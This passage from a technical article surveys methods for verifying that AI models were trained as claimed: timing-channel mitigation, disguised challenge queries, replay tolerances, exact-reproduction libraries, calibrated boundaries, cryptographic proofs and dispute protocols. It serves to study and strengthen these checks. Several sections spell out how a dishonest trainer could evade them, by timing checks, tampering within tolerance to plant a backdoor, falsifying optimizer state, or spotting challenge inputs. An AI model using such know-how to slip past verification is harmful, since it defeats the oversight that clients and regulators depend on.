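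Padding a check that blocks training makes little sense. With the measurements for Qwen3-14B, every 0.9-second step would have to wait another 318.8 seconds, which is enough time for the verifier to check every step. Padding to the longest case also means that rare delays slow the whole run. If a slow disk occasionally stretches a checked step to two seconds, the run becomes 20 times slower.

These costs are calculations. The published evaluations of GOAT, AFTUNE and Witnesses don't measure padding, so its real cost in training verification remains untested.

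### Random delays and fixed release times

Adding a small random delay to every step makes the timing difference less clear but does not remove it. In the example, random delays of up to 80 milliseconds would spread unchecked steps between 100 and 180 milliseconds and checked ones between 180 and 260, so the trainer could still tell them apart.

Delays of up to 160 milliseconds make the ranges of checked and unchecked step times overlap. They average 80 milliseconds, so they add as much time as full padding. Half of the checked steps still take longer than 260 milliseconds, which no unchecked step can do. In 10,000 steps with about 100 checks, the trainer would see around 50 such steps. By doubling that number, it could estimate the check rate to within about 14%.

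If the random delays have no upper limit, the trainer can't tell for certain from any single step whether a check was triggered. But it can average over many steps, and the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as many observations reduce the error to a tenth. With enough observations, the trainer can find out, for instance, whether the verifier checks certain kinds of steps more often than others.

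Research on timing channels offers a better method. *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers) points out that the time of an observable action can in principle carry unlimited information. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a mitigator that sits between a system and its observer and delays outputs so that their timing reveals only a limited amount of information. The user can set any limit, but a stricter one makes the system slower.

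The mitigator releases outputs at predicted times and holds any that are ready early. If an output isn't ready in time, the prediction has failed and the mitigator starts a new period, called an epoch, with a slower schedule. An observer who knows the schedule can learn something from the timing only when a prediction fails.

Myers, in *New methods for controlling timing channels*, derives the limit by counting possibilities. An epoch with at most M outputs can end after any number of them from 0 to M, which gives M + 1 possibilities. For N epochs there are at most (M + 1)^N, so

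leakage ≤ N × log₂(M + 1) bits

If the mitigator doubles the interval after every failure, the number of epochs grows logarithmically with the running time T, and the total leakage grows at most as log² T.

Suppose a mitigator in the earlier example lets a new step start every 110 milliseconds. The first checked step takes 180 milliseconds and misses its slot, so the interval doubles to 220. Every later step fits within the new interval, so the trainer learns only when the first check happened. In a run of 100,000 steps, that is at most 17 bits of information, compared with about 8,000 for the full pattern of checks if 1% of steps are checked. However, the run takes about six hours, an hour more than if every step were padded to a known maximum of 180 milliseconds. If only 4 milliseconds of the check remain visible, every step fits the original 110-millisecond interval and the trainer learns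 nothing from the timing.

A release schedule can hide checks only if the mitigator controls everything the trainer can time. GOAT comes close to this, because the GPU can't start a step until the TEE has updated the parameters and supplied the next random seeds, and the TEE could do both on a schedule. AFTUNE doesn't meet this condition, because the provider starts every step itself. A release schedule also can't hide memory use or reads from storage.

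### Checks disguised as ordinary queries

A verifier can make a check look like normal work instead of hiding when it takes place. *SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) does this for inference, the use of a finished model. A company installs its model on a customer's device, where a TEE runs part of the model and passes the rest to an untrusted GPU. To test the GPU, the TEE occasionally sends it inputs whose correct outputs the TEE already knows.

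The TEE computes ten such pairs in advance for each operation that runs on the GPU. An attacker would soon recognize ten fixed inputs, so the TEE mixes new ones from them. For a linear operation F,

F(a₁X₁ + a₂X₂) = a₁F(X₁) + a₂F(X₂)

If an operation turns 1 into 3 and 2 into 6, the TEE can choose random weights 4 and 5, send 4 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 14, and expect 4 × 3 + 5 × 6 = 42, without running the operation again.

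The TEE sends one of these challenges with every transfer to the GPU, so an attacker learns nothing from how often they occur. The TEE always runs the model's first two operations itself, because otherwise an attacker who knew the customer's query could recognize it among the GPU's inputs and identify the other input as the test.

Shen and colleagues changed parameters on the GPU at random in 10,000 attacks. The challenges detected all of them, 99.9% within ten challenges, and raised no false alarms. Testing took 9.6% to 11.8% of the response time across six models. For a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, it took 74 of 760 milliseconds.

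Shen and colleagues compared the distances between inputs to show that mixed challenges blend in with normal queries. The distances had the same kind of distribution for both, while fixed challenges had a different one. However, all challenges for an operation are weighted sums of the same ten inputs, so any eleven of them are linearly dependent, which is almost never true of ordinary inputs with thousands of numbers. An attacker who recorded a few dozen inputs could use this to pick out the challenges, answer them correctly and falsify everything else. The method also doesn't disguise the timing of a check, because Shen and colleagues exclude attacks based on timing.

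The method doesn't transfer easily to training. It needs answers computed in advance, and Asvadishirehjini and colleagues point out that the parameters change too often for that. It might work for the part of a model that LoRA leaves unchanged.

### Visible checks in Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system copies the optimizer state on every step, so the trainer can't tell from the copy whether a check was triggered. But only a selected step has to wait until the copy is complete and back on the accelerator, which they mark as expensive in their code.

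Their flow control makes the difference easy to see. It treats a step as active while the accelerator computes it, as done when the result exists but still occupies memory, and as retired once the memory is free. An unselected step retires as soon as the selection program reports that there is no challenge, and a selected one only after its replay. The user can choose between two settings:

- With UNCHECKED, no new step starts while a replay is running, so every check causes a pause.
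- With ALWAYS, new steps start as long as the number of active and done steps stays below a limit. A replay takes up one of these places, and training pauses only if the others fill up.

Liu and Sharma report only average times over checked and unchecked steps, so it is unclear how long the pauses last. But the trainer doesn't need to measure them to know when a check happens. The system passes the number of each selected step to the program that runs the training, and the replay uses the trainer's own accelerator, so padding would not hide the checks.

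The security proof doesn't depend on hiding checks from the trainer, and none of its assumptions concern timing or memory. The record states the check probability from the start, and the system selects each step independently. Seeing the checks therefore doesn't change a trainer's chance of getting a tampered step through.

Seeing when a check is triggered does let a trainer start over with less wasted computation. The trainer in the earlier example, which tampers with the first 100 steps and restarts as soon as the system selects one of them, wastes fewer than 200 steps on average. If it learned the results only at the end of a run of 100,000 steps, the same failed attempts would waste about 173,000 steps. Hiding the checks would therefore add a real deterrent if the verifier failed to count restarts, but the trainer could no longer control the machine that runs the replays.

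## Replaying the selected steps and judging a mismatch

The verifier replays a selected step and compares its result with the one the trainer committed to. If the two results differ, the trainer may have tampered with the step, or the two machines may have rounded differently. A tolerance wide enough to accept every honest machine's result can also let some tampering through, so the verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept.

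### One replay from start to finish

In the one-parameter example, an honest trainer starts from a parameter of 2 and a momentum of 0.5, trains on the example (1, 3) and records (2.055, −0.55). To check this step, the verifier works through five stages:

1. It fetches the evidence, which consists of the state before the step, the batch, the random seed and the recorded state after the step. Missing evidence counts as a failure.
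2. It hashes each item and matches it to the commitment. It also checks that the item belongs at this point in the run. In OVIG, for example, the positions in the hash tree show that two states are the start and end of the selected interval.
3. It restores the parameters, the optimizer state and the seed. If the trainer didn't save this state, someone has to rebuild it from an earlier one.
4. It runs the step with the agreed program.
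5. It compares the new result with the recorded one.

The fifth stage requires judgement, unlike the second, where a hash either matches or doesn't. If the trainer recorded 2.055 and the replay gives 2.0550001, the difference is about 0.000005%, which looks like rounding. If the trainer recorded 2.3 instead, the difference is 10.7%.

Jin and colleagues argue that checking hashes is enough to catch most attacks on AFTUNE, and that only altered parameters require a tolerance. They reason that a provider who skips steps has to invent hashes for blocks it never computed. But the provider could instead invent the states and hash them correctly. In the example, it could skip the step and record the old state, (2, 0.5), a second time. The hashes would match, and only the comparison with 2.055 would reveal the skipped step.

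### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

In the fourth stage, the verifier can test the trainer's matrix products instead of recomputing them, as GOAT does with a random vector. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised this test. Take two small matrices:

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], where a semicolon starts a new row.

Their product is [19 22; 43 50]. Suppose the trainer claims C = [19 22; 43 51]. The verifier draws a random vector, say r = (1, 1), and calculates:

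- Br = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15)
- A(Br) = (11 + 30, 33 + 60) = (41, 93)
- Cr = (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94)

The last two results differ, so C is wrong. The vector (1, 0) would have missed the error because it multiplies the column containing the error by zero. If the verifier draws each number in r from 0 and 1, it misses this error half the time. With numbers from 0 to 9, it misses the error one time in ten, and with three independent draws of r, one time in 1,000. Spreading the error over more entries doesn't improve the trainer's chances of escaping detection.

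The check saves work on larger matrices because it never multiplies two matrices together. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes N³ multiplications, N for each of the N² entries. Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes only N², and the check does this three times. In the 2 × 2 example, the check takes more work, 12 multiplications instead of 8.

These odds assume exact arithmetic. On real hardware, rounding can make A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when C was computed honestly, so the verifier again needs a tolerance. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) list an equally efficient check for rounded products among the open problems of their proof system.

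### Why honest replays differ

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example with the numbers 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Adding them in this order at 32 bits and rounding the sum to 16 bits gives 23.390625. Adding 10.02 and 0.2 first gives 23.375. The 32-bit sums differ by only 0.000002, but one rounds up and the other rounds down.

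A GPU splits long sums among thousands of threads, and different types of GPU split them differently because they vary in their number of processing units and amount of fast memory. Srivastava and colleagues got identical models from repeated runs on one type of GPU. Across three types, the models diverged during training, even with the same software and seed and every setting for repeatable results switched on.

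A verifier who finds a suspicious difference can repeat the replay on the trainer's type of GPU with the same software and settings, where rounding should no longer explain a mismatch. A mismatch that remains still doesn't prove intent, because a faulty chip can return a wrong number without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the problem of telling such faults from tampering as unsolved.

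### A fixed tolerance

The simplest rule accepts any replay within a set distance of the record. Jin and colleagues use the relative L2 error:

error = ‖replayed − recorded‖ / ‖recorded‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. If the recorded parameters are (3, 4) and the replay gives (3, 4.01), the error is 0.01/5, or 0.2%.

The tests used bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. Rounding error grew with the number of layers and the number of steps in a block, so larger blocks, which slow training less, need a wider tolerance. But even the smallest parameter changes that planted a backdoor or forced a chosen output were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding error.

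The margin between rounding error and tampering was much smaller in checks on the finished model's answers. The verifier recomputes activations for these checks, and in bfloat16 an attacker could change the model's output with alterations about as small as the rounding error. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 2 and 4 are 0.0156 apart, so the format stores 2.055 as 2.0625. Using float32 reduced the error by three to four orders of magnitude, and Jin and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for checking answers. They note that a provider would seldom have time to work out such an attack before the client expects a reply, but they don't treat this as a guarantee.

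However, fine-tuning often changes parameters very little, so the relative error can be tiny even if the trainer did nothing. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.00001 and a gradient of −1, an honest step moves a parameter from 2 to 2.00001. If the trainer skips the step and records 2 again, the relative error is 0.0005%. The attack tests covered backdoors and forced outputs, which need larger changes, so they don't show that the tolerance would expose skipped work. Dividing the difference by the size of the update would turn the skipped step into a 100% error, but it would also increase the relative error from rounding.

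Early proof-of-learning schemes, which compared parameters in a similar way, proved forgeable within their tolerances.

### Reproducing the result exactly

If an honest replay reproduces the trainer's results exactly, the verifier can compare hashes and needs no tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues achieve this across different GPUs by having the trainer record how it rounded. The trainer computes each layer's output in 64-bit precision and rounds it to 32-bit. The verifier does the same but copies the trainer's rounding direction where its own would differ.

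Suppose the trainer and auditor round to whole numbers. The trainer's GPU computes 2.5001, which rounds up to 3, while the auditor's GPU computes 2.4999, which would round down to 2. The trainer has recorded "up", so the auditor also rounds up to 3. Copying the direction can cause an error when values are close to a whole number. If the trainer gets 3.0001 and the auditor gets 2.9999, both round to 3, but an auditor who copied "down" would get 2. The trainer therefore records "ignore" instead of a direction for values close to a whole number.

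The method produced identical models on every pairing of an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti. Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The compressed record for GPT-2 came to about 20 megabytes per step, so a run of 100,000 steps would need 2 terabytes. Nearly all of this record is unneeded, because the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

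The record also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom. With 25 borderline values in a step, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible outcomes, and a trainer who knows the auditor's GPU can choose among them. Srivastava and colleagues think this freedom is too limited to plant a chosen backdoor, because differences between GPUs changed the model far less than reordering the training data did. Their argument requires the auditor to reject a recorded rounding direction when the auditor's own value is far from the halfway point.

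RepOps, the library that *Verde* introduces, removes the need for the record by fixing the order of the additions. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, such as 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 in the earlier example. RepOps lets the GPU compute the entries in any order but adds the terms within each entry one after another. All machines that follow the same rounding standard then get the same digits.

RepOps slows training because the GPU can no longer split up a long sum. Training a Llama model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 GPU and 374% longer on the smaller T4. LoRA fine-tuning of an eight-billion-parameter Llama took 126% longer. RepOps also handles only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU so far. *Verde* presents support for lower precision as an advantage over recorded rounding, but the published version doesn't offer it, and fewer GPUs follow a common standard at 16 bits.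 *Verde* also objects to the size of the rounding records. This objection is stronger than the paper suggests, because the records came from a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, not the 1.5 billion that the paper reports.

Exact replay adds less overhead when both sides use the same hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that forcing repeatable results slowed a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%. They also warn that calculating gradients for attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, slows by 23% to 82% as texts get longer.

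### A boundary measured on honest machines

Su and colleagues accept that honest machines produce different results, and they measure the difference. Before a job starts, the client or a service it appoints trains honestly for a few intervals and replays them on different GPUs. Each replay yields a second version of the parameters at the end of the interval. OVIG computes a gradient from each version, using the same batch, and compares the two gradients. In the one-parameter example, the recorded value of 2.3 gives a gradient of −0.7, the replayed value of 2.055 gives −0.945, and the difference is 0.245.

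OVIG takes the largest absolute and the largest relative difference for each parameter across the honest replays. It summarizes the absolute and relative differences separately, each by 23 points of its distribution from the 1st percentile to the maximum, and multiplies these values by 3 as a safety margin. A later replay passes only if its absolute and relative differences both stay within the resulting limits at all 23 points.

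The percentiles can distinguish mismatches that have the same L2 distance. If 10,000 entries of a gradient each differ by 0.01, the L2 distance is 1. It is also 1 if a single entry differs by 1 and the rest match. The largest difference is 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the boundary can separate them.

#### How often honest trainers fail

Su and colleagues calibrated OVIG on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. The models were Qwen3-4B, the language model BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. They set the boundary using 100 steps and tested it on the next 3,000. Even without the safety factor, the boundary wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. With the factor, a boundary calibrated on one data set rejected 1.1% of honest intervals on another. Switching among three GPU types caused no false rejections.

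These rates apply to single intervals, but one rejected interval fails the whole audit. In an audit of 25 intervals, about 10% of honest trainers would fail at a rate of 0.433% per interval, and 24% would fail at 1.1%. Su and colleagues assume a rate of 0.5% for a whole audit, which requires about 0.02% per interval. Their tests are too small to establish a rate that low, since even zero rejections in 1,000 intervals are compatible with a true rate of 0.3%.

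#### How well the boundary stops attacks

In their first set of attacks, Su and colleagues dropped a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, computed at 16 bits instead of 32, or altered part of the input. OVIG rejected every tampered interval. With intervals of one step, the differences were on average at least 700 times the boundary.

They also tested an attacker who knows the boundary and stays just inside it. This attacker picked 100 predictions that the model only narrowly got right and added to each update a gradient favouring the runner-up. Without a limit, this changed 86% of the predictions for Qwen3-4B and all of them for BERT-large and ResNet-152. Within OVIG's boundary, it changed none. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when they replaced the boundary with a limit on the L2 distance between parameters.

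| Steps per interval | Qwen3-4B, L2 limit | BERT-large, L2 limit | ResNet-152, L2 limit | All three, OVIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% | 0% |

Tampering that stays inside the boundary passes the check no matter how many intervals the verifier replays, so small effects could add up. In the test on Qwen3-4B, 100 altered steps raised the score of the attacker's preferred word by an average of 0.0000034, compared with 0.618 when the attack didn't have to stay inside the boundary. The experiments don't show whether the effect would grow steadily. If it did, a million steps would raise the score by about 0.03, or about a twentieth of what the unlimited attack achieved in 100 steps.

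#### What longer intervals save

Because the boundary held for long intervals, the trainer can save its state less often. Increasing the interval from 1 step to 2,000 cuts the stored evidence by a factor of 1,996, from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. The evidence sent to each verifier shrinks by the same factor. Su and colleagues estimate that a committee of five verifiers that checks 5% of the intervals adds 14.3% more computation. This estimate depends on replays being considerably faster than training. If replays ran at the trainer's speed, the committee would add 25%.

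These are projections for a run of one million steps that trains only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters with plain gradient descent. Training all four billion would require storing about 8 terabytes of states at the same interval length. AdamW keeps two extra numbers per parameter, which would triple that amount.

#### What the boundary cannot see

The most serious limit is that the comparison can miss a false optimizer state. Suppose the trainer records the correct parameter, 2.055, but changes the momentum from −0.55 to −3. The gradient depends only on the parameter and the batch, so the comparison shows no difference. If the next step uses the same example, it moves the parameter to about 2.42 instead of 2.20. A replay of that step gives the same result because it also starts from the false momentum. OVIG's procedure includes a separate consistency check for the optimizer state, but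 the calibrated boundary doesn't cover it, and Su and colleagues treat attacks on that state as out of scope.

OVIG also misses a false parameter if it doesn't change the gradient on the batch used for the comparison. In the one-parameter model, an example with input 0 gives a gradient of 0 whatever the parameter is, so even a value of 2.3 would pass. Because the schedule is published, the trainer knows in advance which batch will be used. A trainer could try to build a part of the network that responds only to a trigger phrase and stays inactive on that batch. Su and colleagues don't include such an attack in their experiments, and they limit their claim to tampering that shows in the gradients.

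OVIG can save time by comparing a random sample of gradient entries. In the main test, sampling 200,000 of the 24.9 million entries cut the calculation from 7.3 seconds to 0.04 seconds. But the sample has a 45% chance of missing a change that appears in only 100 entries.

### Who runs the replay

The machine that runs the replay affects both how exactly the results can match and who has to reveal what.

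| Replay machine | What the trainer gives up | What the verifier has to trust | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE at the trainer's site | Nothing, if the TEE is secure | The TEE and its manufacturer | Tolerance |
| Verifier's own machines | Parameters and training data | Its own hardware | Exact match on the same type of GPU, otherwise a calibrated boundary |
| Shared machine that neither side fully trusts | Parameters, if the machine leaks | A machine the trainer may have altered | Exact match on two machines from different suppliers |

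A TEE suits a provider that wants to keep its model secret. AFTUNE's TEEs round differently from the GPUs that did the training, so it needs a tolerance when comparing results. Some newer GPUs have built-in TEEs. Srivastava and colleagues warn that extracting the signing key from even one of these GPUs would destroy the guarantee, because an attacker could forge that GPU's statements.

Verifiers with their own machines avoid this risk but need access to the model. Srivastava and colleagues note that a company with a secret model can use only auditors to whom it is willing to show the parameters. They suggest that clients could have two competing providers audit each other. One honest auditor among several is enough to find a deviation. OVIG offers no privacy during an audit because its committee works directly with the model and the data.

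Agreements between states make the choice harder. A government may refuse to send its most capable model to a foreign verifier, and the verifier may not trust a chip that the government bought or had access to. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a few companies make the hardware for trusted execution, and that an international agreement shouldn't depend on any one firm's supply chain. They estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and deploy.

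Two replay machines from different suppliers, one chosen by each side, would make a false "pass" harder to arrange, because both would have to produce it. They would also double the number of places from which the parameters could leak.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a simpler device that the auditor owns. It records hashes of the traffic between the trainer's machines, which makes it harder for the trainer to commit to a run that never took place. But it doesn't replay anything, and it can't monitor traffic between GPUs inside the same machine.

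### Cryptographic proofs after the step

A cryptographic proof can replace the trusted replay machine. The trainer reruns the selected step on its own hardware and produces a short proof that the verifier can check on an ordinary computer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier can confirm that the step was computed correctly without seeing the parameters or the data.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that cover a complete update and names the fine-tuning of small adapters such as LoRA as the natural starting point. The trainer can fold the proofs for single steps into one certificate for the run, and doesn't have to produce them in order. *zkDL* (2023) presents a way to combine proofs from different layers and steps out of training order. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the systems zkMLaaS and VeriML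 prove only randomly chosen parts of a run when a verifier challenges them. Like sampled replays, such proofs leave the other parts of the run unchecked.

Proving a training step takes far longer than running it. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one step on 16 images for a simplified image classifier with 10 million parameters. Their own method took 6 seconds to train and audit a comparable step. For LoRA, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a proving time of about 250 seconds per step on a 13-billion-parameter model.

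Most of these systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed, because they replace rounded decimals with whole numbers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) therefore claims correctness only within stated tolerances for this conversion. Even when a proof is sound, the verifier may still have to decide how much numerical difference to accept.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the arithmetic the GPU actually performed. During training, the trainer commits to six arrays of intermediate results per layer in every step. An auditor later picks a step, an array and some random entries. The trainer loads the saved parameters, reruns the step on a GPU and feeds the intermediate results into a proof program. The program checks them against the commitments and recomputes only the chosen entries, with the same rounding the GPU used. The proof therefore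 takes much less computation, but the method requires training to be exactly repeatable.

They estimate the cost for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, but have not run the full system at that size:

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Repeatable training adds 1.6–8.2% | Reported for a seven-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs |
| Hashing the intermediate results adds 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for an optimized program; a simpler one added 1.6–3.3% |
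| The trainer's total overhead is about 2–10% | Projection from the two figures above |
| Saved parameters for 100 steps take up 81 terabytes | Calculation from the size of the model |
| A deployable prototype takes about 36 months | Forecast that depends on open research problems |

Checking random entries also gives a weaker guarantee than Freivalds' check does in exact arithmetic. If the auditor checks 4,605 entries, it is almost certain to notice when at least 1% of an array is wrong. If the trainer changes a single entry in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the auditor has about a 1 in 3,600 chance of noticing.

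The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that activate only some of their parameters for each word. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see the greatest risk in proving the backward pass, which calculates the gradients. They write that nobody has demonstrated this for a model with a million parameters or more. They must mean proofs of the GPU's own arithmetic, because they credit earlier systems with proving backward passes for larger models in whole-number arithmetic. If proving the backward pass turns out to be infeasible, they expect to have to redesign the protocol.

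## Settling disputes and making honest work pay

If a replay fails, the trainer may reply that the verifier made a mistake or is lying. Someone then has to decide who is right, ideally without repeating the whole run. Trainers and paid checkers also need a reason to work honestly, because a trainer knows that most of its steps will go unchecked and a checker knows that most of its checks will find nothing.

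### Accepted unless someone objects

In optimistic verification, a result stands unless somebody objects within a set period. In the usual arrangement, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the participants put down deposits, one of them posts a result, and the others can dispute it by claiming a different one. An arbiter works out which claim is false, penalizes whoever made it and accepts the other. The method is common on blockchains, where systems called optimistic rollups process transactions off the chain and post only the outcome to it. According to Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, objection periods often last several days so that a congested network or hostile operators can't block an honest objection.

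The guarantee depends on at least one honest party redoing the work and objecting in time. That party can expose a trainer who tampered with even one step, whereas a random check of 1% of steps would miss a single tampered step 99 times out of 100. If nobody redoes the work, the false result is accepted no matter how many steps the trainer tampered with.

A full re-run is therefore better than sampling only if someone carries it out. Suppose a client can replay 1% of the training it buys. It could fully re-run one job in 100, or replay 1% of the steps in every job. Both methods have a 1% chance of catching a trainer who tampers with one step. If the trainer tampers with 458 steps in one job, full re-runs still have a 1% chance, but sampling has a 99% chance.

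Su and colleagues' OVIG system accepts a result by default but always audits a random sample first. A committee settles disputes by majority vote, so most of its members have to be honest. Other protocols need only one honest participant, because they reduce the dispute to something an arbiter can check directly.

### From a whole run to one operation

*Verde* describes a dispute-resolution protocol for a client who gives the same job to two or more trainers. If they return the same model, the client accepts it. Otherwise, a referee with little computing power, who can be the client, finds the first point where the trainers' computations differ. The protocol needs honest trainers to get identical results, so it comes with the RepOps library to make this possible.

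Take a run of 8,000 steps in which one trainer falsifies step 5,043. During training, both trainers save and hash their state at 20 evenly spaced points. When their final hashes differ, they send the referee the other hashes, re-run only the stretch where they first disagree, and hash that stretch at 20 points:

| Round | Distance between hashes | Last matching hash | First differing hash | Steps each trainer re-runs |
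|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 steps | after step 4,800 | after step 5,200 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 steps | after step 5,040 | after step 5,060 | 400 |
| 3 | 1 step | after step 5,042 | after step 5,043 | 20 |

The trainers re-run 420 steps, or 5.25% of the job. With N points per round, they re-run at most 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … of the job, which is under 6% for N = 20 and under 1.1% for N = 100.

For a large model, replaying even one step may take more memory than the referee has, so the protocol divides step 5,043 into its operations. Each trainer lists the operations in an agreed order, with hashes of their inputs and outputs. The hash of step 5,043 from the third round is the root of a hash tree over this list, so neither trainer can now submit a different list.

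If the disputed step is the one from the one-parameter example, with a parameter of 2, a momentum of 0.5 and the training example (1, 3), the lists might look like this:

| Operation | Honest trainer | Dishonest trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: parameter × input | 2 | 2 |
| Error: prediction − correct answer | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient: error × input | −1 | −3.45 |
| New momentum: 0.9 × old momentum + gradient | −0.55 | −3 |
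| New parameter: old parameter − 0.1 × new momentum | 2.055 | 2.3 |

The referee recomputes the first operation on which the lists differ, −1 × 1, and rejects the claimed result of −3.45. It must check the first difference because the dishonest trainer computed the momentum and the new parameter correctly from its false gradient, so checking only the last line would not expose the error.

The referee doesn't always have to calculate. What it does depends on how the two entries differ:

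- If they name different operations or settings, such as a momentum factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the referee looks up the client's specification.
- If they differ in an input that comes from the state before the step, such as the old momentum, the referee asks for a proof that the value belongs to the hash tree both trainers accepted. Only the honest trainer can supply one.
- If they differ in an input that comes from an earlier operation in the same step, the referee looks at that operation's output, on which both lists agree.
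- If only the outputs differ, the referee recomputes the operation.

### What Verde costs and when it fails

The saved points reduce the amount of hashing. *Verde* reports that hashing the parameters and Adam's optimizer state takes about 2.5 seconds for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 15 seconds for one with eight billion. Hashing the larger model after each of 8,000 steps would take 33 hours, but hashing it 20 times would take five minutes.

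Storage is a bigger burden. The paper's estimate is a few hundred gigabytes for the eight-billion-parameter model with N = 20, and a few terabytes with N = 100, but this includes only the parameters. To re-run a stretch of training, the trainers also need the optimizer state, which for Adam is twice the size of the parameters, so twenty complete states take up about 1.9 terabytes.

The paper estimates that recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Its evaluation measures the slowdown from RepOps, but not how long a complete dispute takes. Most of the computation comes from training the model twice. With the 67% slowdown on an A100, two trainers together use about 3.3 times the computing time of one ordinary run, even if they never disagree.

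If at least one trainer is honest, the referee always accepts the correct model. If they all cheat in different ways, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the last one's false model. If they all submit the same false model, there is no dispute. *Verde* therefore calls for a large pool of trainers who are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, which could happen if they rent from the same data centre.

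Running the referee on a blockchain would be difficult. Ethereum's programs have no built-in arithmetic for decimals, and Allen and colleagues argue that the referee must hold the whole program and be able to compute large matrix products. Existing rollups avoid this by narrowing a dispute to a single processor instruction, but they must update a hash tree whenever the computation writes to memory, which is too slow for machine learning. Allen and colleagues still list the best optimistic method for checking training as an open question.

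### Searching by halves

In the scheme by Srivastava and colleagues, a client who already has a model and suspects something is wrong asks an auditor to repeat the training run. The auditor uses the recorded rounding to get identical results. The trainer and auditor each build a hash tree over their checkpoints and compare roots. If the roots differ, they use binary search to find the first mismatch.

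With eight checkpoints, for example, they first compare the hashes that cover checkpoints 1 to 4. If these match, the first mismatch is in checkpoints 5 to 8, so they compare the hashes that cover 5 and 6 together. If these differ, they compare the hashes for checkpoint 5 alone. If those match, the trainer's results first depart from the auditor's between checkpoints 5 and 6. Each comparison halves the range, so 8,000 checkpoints take only 13 comparisons.

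Verde sends a list of up to 100 hashes at once instead of using binary search, because the list takes up only about 3 kilobytes and sending it is faster than exchanging several messages. Its trainers also produce finer checkpoints during the dispute, whereas a binary search can only narrow the dispute to the gap between two checkpoints that both sides recorded. If they recorded one every 400 steps, 400 steps remain in dispute.

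A judge then has to decide what happened in that stretch. Srivastava and colleagues assume the judge can do only a little computing, such as one pass over the training data, and can penalize either the trainer or an auditor who raised a false alarm. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash within the time limit fails the audit.

Including the slowdowns from recorded rounding, a fully audited job takes about 2.5 to 3.1 times the computing time of an ordinary run. That is slightly less than two trainers using RepOps need on an A100. But the client pays for the audit only when it suspects something, and a hidden backdoor gives little cause for suspicion.

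### Why paid checkers stop checking

A paid checker may earn more by reporting "pass" without checking. Suppose it costs $1 to check a piece of work, and a checker earns $50 more for catching a cheat than for passing the work. If fewer than one piece in 50 is fraudulent, checking costs more than it brings in. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that this happens for any fixed reward once cheating is rare enough. So if checking makes cheating rare, checkers lose their reason to check, and once they stop, cheating becomes profitable again.

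Economists call a situation an equilibrium if nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves that if the checker can report only "pass" or "fail", no payment scheme makes it an equilibrium for trainer and checker both to be honest all the time. *opML* (2024) calculates the equilibrium that results instead, in which both sides act at random. The trainer cheats with a probability equal to the cost of checking divided by the sum of the checker's reward for catching a cheat and its loss from missing one. If checking costs $100 and the reward and loss add up to $10,000, the trainer cheats 1% of the time.

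The problem affects hired committees. It is milder when a client checks its own model, because the client bears the loss, and it doesn't arise when a TEE runs the replays. OVIG pays its committee enough to cover the replays, but the payment rule doesn't penalize a member who votes "accept" without replaying anything. Su and colleagues assume most members are honest, although they also assume participants choose whatever pays best.

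### Planted errors and other remedies

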